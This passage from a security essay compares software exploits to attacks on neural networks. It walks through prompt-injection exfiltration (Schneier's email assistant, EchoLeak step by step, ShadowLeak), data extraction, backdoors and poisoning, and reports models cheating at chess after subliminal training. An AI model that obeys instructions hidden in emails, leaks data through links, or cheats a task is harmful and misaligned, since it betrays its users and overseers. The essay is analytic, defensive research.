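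Cryptographers have two advantages that developers of neural networks lack. First, they can choose a function purely for its resistance to attack, so they can pick one that gives an attacker no clues about where to search. A neural network has to learn from examples and treat similar inputs similarly, so it inevitably gives clues. Second, cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must not achieve, and define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power. No one has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, so developers have no precise security claim to prove.

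The scale of protection also differs. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and takes the defender almost no effort to add. The improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours took considerable investment and was equivalent to adding a little more than five bits to a key.

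## Weird machines: how a malfunction becomes programmable

An attacker who has found an input that makes a system fail may still have no use for the failure. For the third premise to hold, the attacker must also be able to steer the failure. Software attackers call what they steer a weird machine. *What are Weird Machines?*, an online guide from Dartmouth, traces the term to a 2009 talk about attackers who find something programmable inside a target and program it with crafted inputs. Sergey Bratus and colleagues sketched the history of the idea in 2011. The guide's examples include logic circuits made out of internet routers and a computer that works entirely through a processor's handling of page faults, without executing ordinary instructions.

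People who wrote attacks professionally shared the idea informally for years before Dullien (2017) turned it into a set of definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Whether a neural network can have a weird machine depends on the term's exact definition.

### The intended machine and its emulator

A computer has finite memory, so any program running on it has a finite number of possible states. The program's design is therefore a finite-state machine, which has a set of states, a starting state, and rules that give the next state and output for each combination of state and input. Dullien calls this the intended finite-state machine. Programmers rarely write it out, and for most software it exists only as an incomplete specification and some ideas in the programmer's head.

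The programmer has to make a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine, so Dullien treats the program as an emulator. It represents each intended state by some pattern in memory and carries out each intended transition as a series of small steps.

His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A user sends a password and a second number. If no stored pair has that password, the server stores the two numbers as a new pair. Otherwise, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair.

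Dullien sorts the states of the real computer into three groups. A sane state represents some state of the intended machine, which here means that memory holds a valid set of pairs. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended transition, for instance when the server has written a new password but not yet its secret. It must always lead to the end of that transition before the server prints anything, whatever the user sends next. Every other state is a weird state. For example, a state in which two stored pairs have the same password is weird, because the intended machine never stores such pairs.

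Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware can also produce them. The program usually cannot detect that anything is wrong, so it keeps applying its rules to a state they weren't designed for. It thereby becomes a different computer, called a weird machine, which takes the user's inputs as its instructions.

People normally think of the code as the program and the user's input as the data. An attacker controls the input, so for the attacker the input is the program and the contents of memory are the data it works on. The two views are mathematically equivalent, and the difference has no practical importance while the computer stays in sane states, because inputs can then do only what the designer allowed. From a weird state, inputs may be able to do much more.

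But a weird machine has no documentation, so the attacker has to work out what each input does by studying the code and the machine's starting state. Nobody knows beforehand how many states it can reach or how much it can compute, and its instructions are often extremely awkward to use.

Dullien defines exploitation in three stages. The attacker first brings the program into a suitable sane state (setup), then moves it into a weird state, and finally programs the weird machine until it violates a security property. A security property states precisely what the intended machine never does, or does only with a certain probability. For the server, the property is that an attacker can do no better than guess passwords, so sending n requests gives at most n chances in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) of seeing the secret that another user has stored under a random password. A weird state that never leads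 to such a violation is one of Felten's harmless failures.

### Nine requests and one flipped bit

Dullien's attacker can stop the server once, at any moment, flip a single bit of its memory and let it continue. The bit can be anywhere except in the seven cells that stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers have so much control, but a design that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

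He then wrote the server in two ways. The more efficient version keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record fills three neighbouring memory cells, which contain the password, the secret and a link, meaning the address of the next record. The server also keeps a list of free records and the address of the first one. If the cells are numbered from the beginning of the storage area, the attack goes like this:

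1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8.
2. The defender stores a pair. The password goes into cell 9 and the secret into cell 10.
3. The attacker retrieves two of the three pairs and stores two new ones in their place. The link in cell 5 now points to cell 6, where the attacker's last record begins, and the next free record begins at cell 12.
4. The attacker flips one bit in cell 5, which changes the link from 6 to 7.
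5. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. It is the secret from the attacker's own last record, so the attacker knows it. The server follows the bad link, reads cells 7, 8 and 9 as a record, finds that the password matches, and prints cell 8. It then frees the "record" by writing the address of the next free one, 12, into the third cell.
6. That third cell is cell 9, which contained the defender's password. The defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12, and the server prints the defender's secret.

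| Cell | What it contains | How the server should read it | How it reads it through the bad link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Skips it |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Link |

The attacker sent nine requests, all of a kind the server is designed to answer. Nine guesses would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. The attacker never learned the original password and didn't need to, because the server replaced it with a number the attacker could predict.

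The server also executed its own instructions in their proper order. Many defences against software attacks, known as control-flow integrity, check this order and would have detected nothing. Dullien thinks that attackers usually hijack the order of instructions for convenience, because it lets them switch from the weird machine, which is hard to program, to the well-documented ordinary processor.

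### A server that one flipped bit cannot break

Dullien's other version of the server stores the pairs in 10,000 consecutive cells, with no links between them, and searches from the beginning at every request. This is slower, but he proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker no significant advantage.

The proof works by imitating the flip's effect with ordinary requests. Suppose the flip alters a stored password. An attacker who knew the old password could have achieved the same result by retrieving the pair and storing it again under the altered password. An attacker who didn't know the old password doesn't know the altered one either. Nearly the same argument applies to a flip that alters a secret. The only complication is that the new pair has to land in the same cells as the old one. The attacker may first have to fill up to 4,999 empty places with dummy pairs and remove them afterwards,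 which takes up to 9,998 requests.

Two kinds of flip put the server into a weird state. One gives two pairs the same password, and the other turns a secret into zero. The resulting weird machine can do almost nothing in either case. Each further request either returns the server to a sane state or leaves it in another weird state of the same kind, and an attacker could obtain everything the server prints without the flip.

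An attacker without the flip can therefore imitate any attacker who has it, in at most 10,000 extra steps. Even if every extra step were a new guess at the password, the chance of success would rise by only about two in a million. The proof assumes that the server is secure as long as nobody corrupts its memory, and it covers only a single flip. Dullien also leaves readers to check two claims about what the code can do.

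The two versions differ because of what counts as a valid number. Almost any number can be a password or a secret, so damage to the flat array usually produces a state the server could have reached anyway. A link has at most 5,001 valid values out of 4.3 billion (one for each of the 5,000 records, plus an end marker), and the server uses it to decide where to write.

Dullien draws a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. The pessimistic one is that most flawed programs, even those that consist of little more than a linked list, are exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare. Experts are also bad at recognising the exceptions. He cites flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, as well as random bit flips caused by faulty memory chips. In each case, much of the profession was convinced that no attacker could make meaningful use of the flaw, until attackers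 or researchers did so. He suspects that the exceptions are hard to recognise because experts would have to prove that certain programs cannot be written for a computer that nobody has programmed before.

Designers can sometimes rule out exploitation altogether against an attacker whose powers they have stated. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for changing the design over adding another layer of protection. Dullien compares a defence that blocks one method of attack to a ban on one idiom in a programming language. The attacker has to find another way to write the same thing only once, and can then reuse it. Dullien prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program immediately.

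### A computer inside an image file

Real attackers don't get a free bit flip, so they have to reach the weird state through a programming error. In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured an attack, later named FORCEDENTRY, that a customer of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group had used against a Saudi activist's iPhone. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analyzed it and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple user name, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

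The attack arrived as an iMessage attachment with a name ending in ".gif". Apple's software detected the format from the file's contents, not its name, so the attacker could use any of more than 20 image formats. The file was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a late-1990s format for black-and-white scans. A JBIG2 image is in effect a list of drawing commands. The format saves space by storing one copy of each letter shape and drawing it wherever a similar letter occurs. It can then correct the differences by combining the pixels already on the page with new ones, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR.

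The flaw was in how the decoder counted shapes. It stored the total in a 32-bit number, and the attacker's file pushed the total past that number's limit, so it wrapped round to a small value. The decoder then reserved too little memory for the shapes and wrote past the end of it. By itself, this flaw would have made the decoder try to write more than 32 gigabytes and crash. But the attacker had arranged the phone's memory so that the first few stray writes stopped the rest and also changed the recorded height of the page to an enormous number, which let drawing commands reach memory far outside the page.

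This was the weird state, and the drawing commands became the instructions of the weird machine. The four logical operations, applied to single bits, are enough to build a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit. JBIG2 has no scripting language, so NSO's programmers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. This computer searched the phone's memory, did the arithmetic the attack needed, and ran the first steps of the escape from the restricted area where iMessage handled such files. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

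Few exploits are this elaborate. In 2023 NSO attacked iPhones through another image format, WebP. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) calls "completely wrong" his hunch that he would find a second computer built out of image operations. The flaw let the attackers write one nearly fixed number 88 bytes past the end of a table before the decoder detected the error and stopped reading the image. The image data took up only about one kilobyte. The attackers put their effort into 5.5 megabytes of metadata, which caused nearly half a million memory allocations, apparently to put the right data where the number would be written.

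An exploit therefore does not have to contain a general-purpose computer. Under Dullien's definition, a weird machine only has to be powerful enough to violate the security property. The WebP case also supports his warning about judging flaws by appearance. A bug that writes one number and then stops the program looks almost useless, but this one compromised iPhones running the latest software.

### Reprogramming an image classifier

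People who attack image classifiers usually want to cause any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) tried for something closer to a weird machine. They wanted to make a classifier perform a task of the attacker's choice, on pictures the attacker had not yet seen, without changing its weights.

The researchers took six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. One new task was to count the white squares in a small picture. They placed this picture inside a large frame of coloured noise and matched the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then used gradients to adjust the noise until the network gave the right answers. The finished frame is the program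 because it works for every picture of squares, which serve as its data.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Recognising digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Sorting small colour photographs into ten classes | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| Recognising handwritten digits, untrained networks | 10.3% to 45.4% for five, 93.3% for the sixth |

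Guessing would give about 10% in the digit and photograph tasks. The result for shuffled pixels is the most surprising. A shuffled digit doesn't look like anything in ImageNet, so the network can't be relying on a resemblance between the old task and the new one. Adversarial training hardly mattered, and one network scored 97.5% on digits with or without it. The frame could also be much smaller, or almost too faint to see, with some loss of accuracy.

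The attack depends on the network being nonlinear. In a linear model, each score is the sum of separate contributions from the frame and the picture. A frame could push the model towards one label for all pictures, but it could not change how the model treats the picture. In a nonlinear network, the frame can switch parts of the calculation on or off.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, studied this switching mathematically in a simple network with one hidden layer and random weights, using a task with two classes. Some hidden units push the output towards the right answer for the new task, and others push it towards the wrong one. The frame they construct leaves the helpful units alone and makes the unhelpful ones less active. They prove that for large inputs this can bring the expected accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, if the hidden layer has no more units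 than the input has numbers and the task is not too hard.

Englert and Lazić also tested larger untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that their own poor results with such networks might come from badly scaled weights. Englert and Lazić adjusted the layers that rescale the signals inside the networks and blended the picture and the frame in a different way. With random weights, the networks reached 72% to 92% accuracy on handwritten digits. They also prove that training can make a network harder to reprogram. If their simple network trains long enough on a certain kind of well-separated data, its accuracy on some new tasks falls to that of a coin toss, whatever frame the attacker uses.

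This partly supports the third premise, because it shows that an input can work as a program for a network. Elsayed and colleagues compare it to a weird machine, but they add that the attacker gets no access to the computer on which the network runs. Their main worries are theft of computing power and use of a service for purposes its owner forbids, such as solving the picture puzzles that keep spam programs from opening accounts. Their attacker also knew the network's weights and trained each frame for at least 60,000 steps.

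The results for random networks weaken the comparison further. A network with random weights has no intended task, so it can't be malfunctioning when somebody gets it to read digits. Reprogramming seems to exploit the general flexibility of such networks rather than a particular glitch. Other researchers have used this flexibility for legitimate purposes, such as getting ImageNet classifiers to classify DNA sequences.

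### Data and instructions in one channel

Language models are built to follow instructions in their input. But they also read a great deal of text that should not instruct them, such as emails and web pages, and everything arrives as one sequence of tokens. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this to the American telephone network of the 1960s. Commands to the network's switches travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who played a 2,600 hertz tone into a pay phone, even with a toy whistle from a cereal box, could call for free. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the problem remained until the 1980s, when a new system moved the control signals to a separate channel.

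Several of the best-known attacks on ordinary software have the same cause. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name, and the database executes it. Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on a language model. Schneier describes an email assistant that obeys an incoming message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence.

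Schneier doubts that developers can copy the telephone companies' solution, since a language model's usefulness depends on letting the text it reads change what it does. For example, a user may ask an assistant to deal with whatever their landlord asks for in an email. The email is then both data and instruction, and the assistant has to use judgement to decide which requests the user would want carried out.

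Developers try to separate instructions from data by surrounding each piece of text with tags that mark its role, for example as the user's words or as the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that detect which role a model internally assigns to each token. They were built from an experiment that placed the same ordinary web text inside different tags, so that only the tags varied. The probes showed that writing style and tags affect the same internal features, and that style determines the role when the two conflict. If a web page contains a passage written like a user's request, the model represents it internally as the user's request. The tags are therefore a much weaker barrier than a separate telephone line for control signals.

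Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a test of this separation that puts an unrelated instruction either among the user's instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. All the models they tested fell well short. Better prompts and additional training either made little difference or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, but researchers have not declared the problem solved. *ASIDE* (2025) looks for a solution in the network's architecture and uses the same kind of test, with 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, still thought real resistance would require fundamental advances in AI science.

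Prompt injection gives an attacker much of what a weird machine would, without the work of building one. NSO's programmers had to construct an adder out of drawing commands. If an email assistant accepts injected instructions, the attacker can write them in English and use the assistant's existing access to the mailbox. In Dullien's terms, the attacker uses the well-documented machine directly. The assistant is less reliable than a processor, though, because the model may refuse or misunderstand the instructions.

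Weird machines in the strict sense can still appear in the software around a model. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) applies language-theoretic security to this software, treating every input format as a language and every program that reads it as a possible weird machine. Applications often ask a model for output in a fixed format, which a program called a parser then reads. At one company that routes requests to language models, about 21% of requests involved such output and about 33% involved calls to tools. Developers usually write the parsers piecemeal and run them alongside the main application without any isolation. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce malformed output that exploits a bug in the parser. The paper is mostly a warning, and most of its examples are hypothetical, but parsers have a long record of such bugs,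 as the JBIG2 decoder illustrates.

### Whether a network can have weird states

Dullien can define a weird state only because he has an intended machine to compare the real one with. He thinks no one can say what a flaw is without knowing what the flawless version would have done. A neural network has two possible intended machines, and neither works well.

One way to define the intended machine is by the arithmetic, which is clear because developers write ordinary code that multiplies and adds numbers in a certain order. The code presumably did all its sums correctly even when ChatGPT answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute". By this standard, the computer stayed in a sane state throughout, as did each classifier that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed.

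The other candidate is the behaviour the developers wanted. They have policies and examples, but no rule that gives the right reply to every input. Without such a rule, nobody can sort the network's internal states into sane and weird. An embedding that training has barely updated resembles a weird state, but only by analogy, and none of Dullien's proofs apply to it.

A malfunction is programmable only if the odd state lasts while further inputs act on it, and if the attacker can predict and combine the effects of those inputs. Rumbelow and Watkins found hundreds of isolated malfunctions, which do not amount to an instruction set. An image classifier keeps nothing in memory from one picture to the next, so a frame can run only one fixed calculation. Elsayed and colleagues point out that recurrent networks, which do keep a memory, can in principle compute anything a computer can. An attacker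 would need only a few inputs that perform simple operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, though Elsayed and colleagues suggested this attack as future work and did not demonstrate it. A language model also has a kind of memory, since it rereads the whole conversation before each new token, so a similar attack on one is not far-fetched.

The third premise, however, requires only that an attacker can steer a failure, and attackers can do that without a weird machine. The adversary that beat KataGo led it into a loss using only legal positions, and the adaptive attacks on language models produced the forbidden behaviour the attacker wanted. Steering is therefore well established for neural networks, although not for every glitch. Nobody has shown a use for most glitch tokens.

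Dullien's warning about judging flaws by eye applies at least as strongly to neural networks, because engineers understand a trained network far less well than they do an image decoder. The warning is a reason to doubt such judgments, but it doesn't show that any particular glitch is dangerous. Someone showed that Sendmail and Apache were exploitable by writing the exploits, and someone would have to do the same for a given glitch.

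His optimistic conclusion can also hold if the security property concerns the whole system rather than the model alone. A company that cannot specify every correct reply from its assistant can still specify that the assistant never deletes anything from the customer database. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend either having an ordinary program check such rules before any tool runs or giving the model a sandbox with a temporary copy of the database. If the checking program is small and correct, the rule holds no matter what an attacker makes the model write, much as the flat array protects the secret no matter which bit the attacker flips. This works only for properties that someone can state exactly, so it cannot enforce a ban on harmful advice.

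## How harmless oddities are combined into attacks

An attacker may be able to control a failure that is too small to do harm by itself, such as one sentence that slips past a filter or one odd link in an assistant's answer. The second half of the third premise is that small faults can be combined into a harmful attack. In what security professionals call an exploit chain, an attacker uses several flaws in sequence, each providing what the attacker needs to use the next. FORCEDENTRY, the attack that used an image file to build a virtual computer, was an exploit chain.

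### Why layers stop accidents better than attackers

Companies usually protect a system with several checks in a row, so that one check catches what another misses. Suppose a harmful message has to pass three checks, and each misses one such message in 1,000. If the misses are independent, about one in a billion random harmful messages gets past all three. A service that received a million harmful messages a day would let one through about every three years.

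An attacker can get past three checks one at a time instead of waiting for all three to fail at once. Suppose the message has three parts, and each check looks at only one of them. The attacker varies the first part until the first check passes it, which takes 1,000 tries on average, then keeps that part and starts on the second. All three parts take about 3,000 tries on average, and 6,300 are enough for a 95% chance of success. Getting past n checks that each miss a fraction p takes about 1/pⁿ tries by chance, but only about n/p with this method. A fourth check would make accidental failures a thousand times rarer but add only a third to the attacker's work.

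The calculation assumes that the attacker can change each part separately, see which check failed, and keep trying. The number of tries needed depends heavily on the first two assumptions.

| What the attacker can do | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Vary the parts separately and see which check failed | 3,000 |
| Vary the parts separately, but see only whether the first check passed | 1,001,000 |
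| See only whether the whole message got through | 1,000,000,000 |

Hiding which check failed therefore protects a system far more than adding a fourth check, because an attacker with no clues has to satisfy all three at once. A company can return the same refusal whichever check failed, although the response time may still reveal which one it was. The search also becomes much harder if the checks all examine the same words, because a change that satisfies the second check may undo what satisfied the first.

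A lockout forces an attacker to use more accounts. If the company closes an account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has about a one in eight million chance of passing all three checks before it closes. But whatever the attacker learns from one account still applies to the next, so 300 accounts would be enough on average. A lockout gives no protection if the attacker can buy the same product and practice on it in private.

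The once-in-a-billion figure assumes that the checks fail independently, but checks trained on similar examples probably share blind spots. If one in ten of the messages that fool the first check also fool the other two, a random message gets through once in 10,000. An attacker would then need about 10,000 tries, even without feedback. Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys failed for the same reason.

An attack that combines several oddities needs every step to work, so a defender can stop it with one check that never misses, even if the other checks are weak.

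### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and passing them to a language model. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explained how the attack worked.

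The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email get the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and write that item into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tries to load the image, and the request carries the secret to the attacker's server.

| Barrier | Why it failed | What the attacker gained |
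|---|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks instructions aimed at Copilot | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI | The instructions reached the model |
| A filter that removes links to outside sites | It missed some of the ways to write a link | An answer could contain a link with the secret in it, if the user clicked |
| The need for a click | Browsers load images automatically | No click was necessary, but the browser refused to contact the attacker's site |
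| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request | The secret reached the attacker |

The researchers first got past the last barrier through SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to an unknown site. They kept looking and found a way through Teams. They also added a line to the email telling the recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite the email as a source.

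This attack matched the conditions of the 3,000-try calculation almost exactly. Each barrier checked a different part of the attack, and the researchers could see which one had stopped them. They could also read the list of permitted sites, because Copilot's web page has to send it to the browser.

Copilot's retrieval system was the only part Aim Labs could not inspect. The team wanted it to retrieve the email for as many different questions as possible. Retrieval systems often use a network called an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Aim Labs tested one of OpenAI's encoders and found that garbling some of a text's characters could make it register as less similar to the original than two unrelated topics were to each other. A language model could probably still read the garbled version. This glitch was potentially useful, but the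 team did not know which encoder Copilot used, so they couldn't tune the trick to it. Instead, they repeated the instructions under ordinary headings about topics such as staff leave, which was enough.

EchoLeak is good evidence that small faults can combine into an attack on a system that contains a language model, but weaker evidence that AI glitches combine with each other. Neural networks failed only at the first barrier, where the classifier did not flag the email and the model then followed its instructions. The other faults were ordinary web flaws, and the Teams service by itself was one of Felten's harmless failures. Even the model's response to the email is a borderline glitch, since human assistants also fall for deceptive emails.

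*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production AI system, but the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers.

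Aim Security also sold protection against such attacks, which is a reason to discount some of Ravia's superlatives. Willison (2025) was less impressed by EchoLeak's novelty and called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. ShadowLeak, a later attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, needed fewer steps. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak in repeated controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network logs might not have recorded it.

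Reddy and Gujral compare possible defences on paper, without having reproduced the attack. According to their table, strict rules about where the browser may connect would stop the final leak, as would asking a person for approval, but labelling outside text would not. They rate another remedy more highly in their text than in the table, arguing that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. These remedies fit the arithmetic, since reliably blocking one step of an attack does more than adding another unreliable filter.

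### A repeated word that released training data

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues describe a seemingly harmless request they made to ChatGPT, which was to repeat the word "poem" forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small fraction of the replies contained passages copied directly from the training data.

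A language model first learns to continue text from its training collection and only later, in dialogue training, learns to behave like an assistant. Nasr's team hoped to return ChatGPT to the earlier behaviour, in which it is more likely to output memorised passages. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarises the work, reports that their method made ChatGPT output training data 150 times more often than in normal use.

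This attack is crude because the attacker can't choose which passage comes out. They must collect a great many replies and then check which passages are genuine. The same oddity was much less useful against another model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test by Nasr's team in which Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted in 44% of 3,750 runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the stray text were verbatim training data. An attacker would still have to work out which tokens those were, and the paper calls this prohibitively expensive. In the paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to drift, but GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word.

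### Training data in which every item looks harmless

The attacks described so far use a finished model. An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data may also be able to change behaviour that has no obvious connection to those examples. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) summarises two results that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Fine-tuning on code with security flaws made models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century, even on other topics. The bird result was broad in GPT-4.1, much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in the small model Qwen3-8B, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

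Another of these datasets is closer to an exploit chain. It consists of questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as that the speaker was born in Austria. Each answer is true and innocuous by itself, but a model fine-tuned on the whole set can take on Hitler's persona. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post about whether examples in a prompt can do the same without fine-tuning, suggests that the model may learn one broad hypothesis about who is speaking, instead of a separate correction for each question, because that hypothesis accounts for all the answers at once.

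This could defeat a filter that examines one answer at a time. Suppose a model initially assigns the persona a probability of one in a million, and each answer is ten times likelier if the persona is right. After six answers the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But each answer alone shifts the odds only by a factor of ten, which is too little to justify removing it.

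A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Betley and colleagues used odd generalisation to build "inductive backdoors", in which the model extends what it learned to triggers that were not in its training. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that one such backdoor acted as a narrow bias tied to certain topics and did not switch the whole model into a different mode. This narrowness limits the damage, but it also explains why the paper's general detection method missed the backdoor.

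More varied training seems to make a trigger broader. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained a coding model to insert security flaws when it inferred that it was working among other AI agents, then tested it on five kinds of evidence of other agents that it had not seen in training. After training on many other kinds of evidence, the model inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases by one measure and 66% by another. After narrow training, the first figure was 18.5%. The varied dataset was also larger, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from variety. They also trained the bad behaviour directly, so only the trigger had to generalise.

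### Traits passed on through numbers

Even data that carries no visible meaning can pass on a trait. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, describe the basic design:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything else.
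3. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the numbers.
4. The student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that, unlike a love of owls, might be useful to an attacker. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained student models on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. Neither students nor teachers answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

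The team also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to tamper with the game. Students trained on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students that learned from unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone does not produce the effect.

These results matter to a would-be poisoner because no reader of the data could spot the trait. But an attacker faces two practical obstacles. The first is that the students in both experiments learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a published dataset would not normally include. With only the written numbers, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as with the probabilities, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The second is that the teacher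 and student usually have to come from the same original model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on skill at counting letters to a model from a different family, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits did cross between models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

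Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger doubt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. They found that subliminal learning was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the fixed text at the start of each conversation. One model named a wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening text as the training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left that text out.

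They call subliminal learning an unstable channel, and *Beyond Owls* does not refute this, since all its students used LoRA. For now, an attacker would have to know or guess the victim's original model, training method and opening text. The channel may be more worrying inside a company that trains new models on the output of its own older ones, because the original model is then likely to match without anyone arranging it. The teacher need not even write the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student learned only from its own answers and a judge's scores, and still picked up a hidden trait of the judge.

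### From chance discoveries to a search

By 2026 researchers knew of only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites one accidental case in a commercial product, a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The team then automated the search for such datasets.

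The team chose eight target behaviours, including resistance to being shut down and recommending self-harm. Each dataset had to look like ordinary training data, not reveal the side effect to a reader, and make a model fine-tuned on it show the target behaviour more often. In one of the four search methods, a language model repeatedly edited descriptions of datasets and kept those that scored best. Each candidate dataset had about 150 questions and answers, and the team tried it on a small model with 1.7 billion weights. Judges that had played no part in the search then scored the candidates again.

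This produced 6,575 datasets, many of which also worked on models of other sizes and families. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and tried to pick each one's side effect from two options. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, so automatic screening of training data may be more promising than human reading.

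Some of the 6,575 datasets may have only a small effect, because a dataset counts if it raises the behaviour above the statistical uncertainty in the model's original rate and at least three test answers show it. Some search methods also drew many datasets from one trained generator, so the total does not represent thousands of independent discoveries. Still, the experiment supports the second premise for training data as well as for prompts, because a search found large numbers of effects that people had previously found one at a time.

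### Glitch tokens and a missing emoji

Glitch tokens have been public since 2023 and still have few known uses, though they are neither scarce nor hard to find. *Fishing for Magikarp* found them in a wide range of models by combining an analysis of the tokenizer and the model's weights with test prompts. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) looks for them without access to the weights, by checking where a model's confidence in a single token is unusually low.

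Rumbelow and Watkins could not control which wrong word ChatGPT wrote, and the chatbot had no access to a mailbox or bank account that a wrong word could affect. A glitch token would be more useful to an attacker if it made a filter misclassify the surrounding text, but the attacker would have to test for that separately.

The seahorse emoji is a similar case. No such emoji exists, but in 2025 some chatbots wrote that it did when users asked for it. They produced a fish or a horse, followed it with a correction, and tried again, sometimes for many lines. The user got an amusing reply, and the company's most obvious loss was the cost of computing it.

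### What separates the attacks from the curiosities

Whether an oddity became an attack may have depended on how much the attacker controlled the result, whether the attacker could reach something valuable, and how reliably the failure repeated.

| Oddity | Control over the result | What is within reach | Repeatability | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
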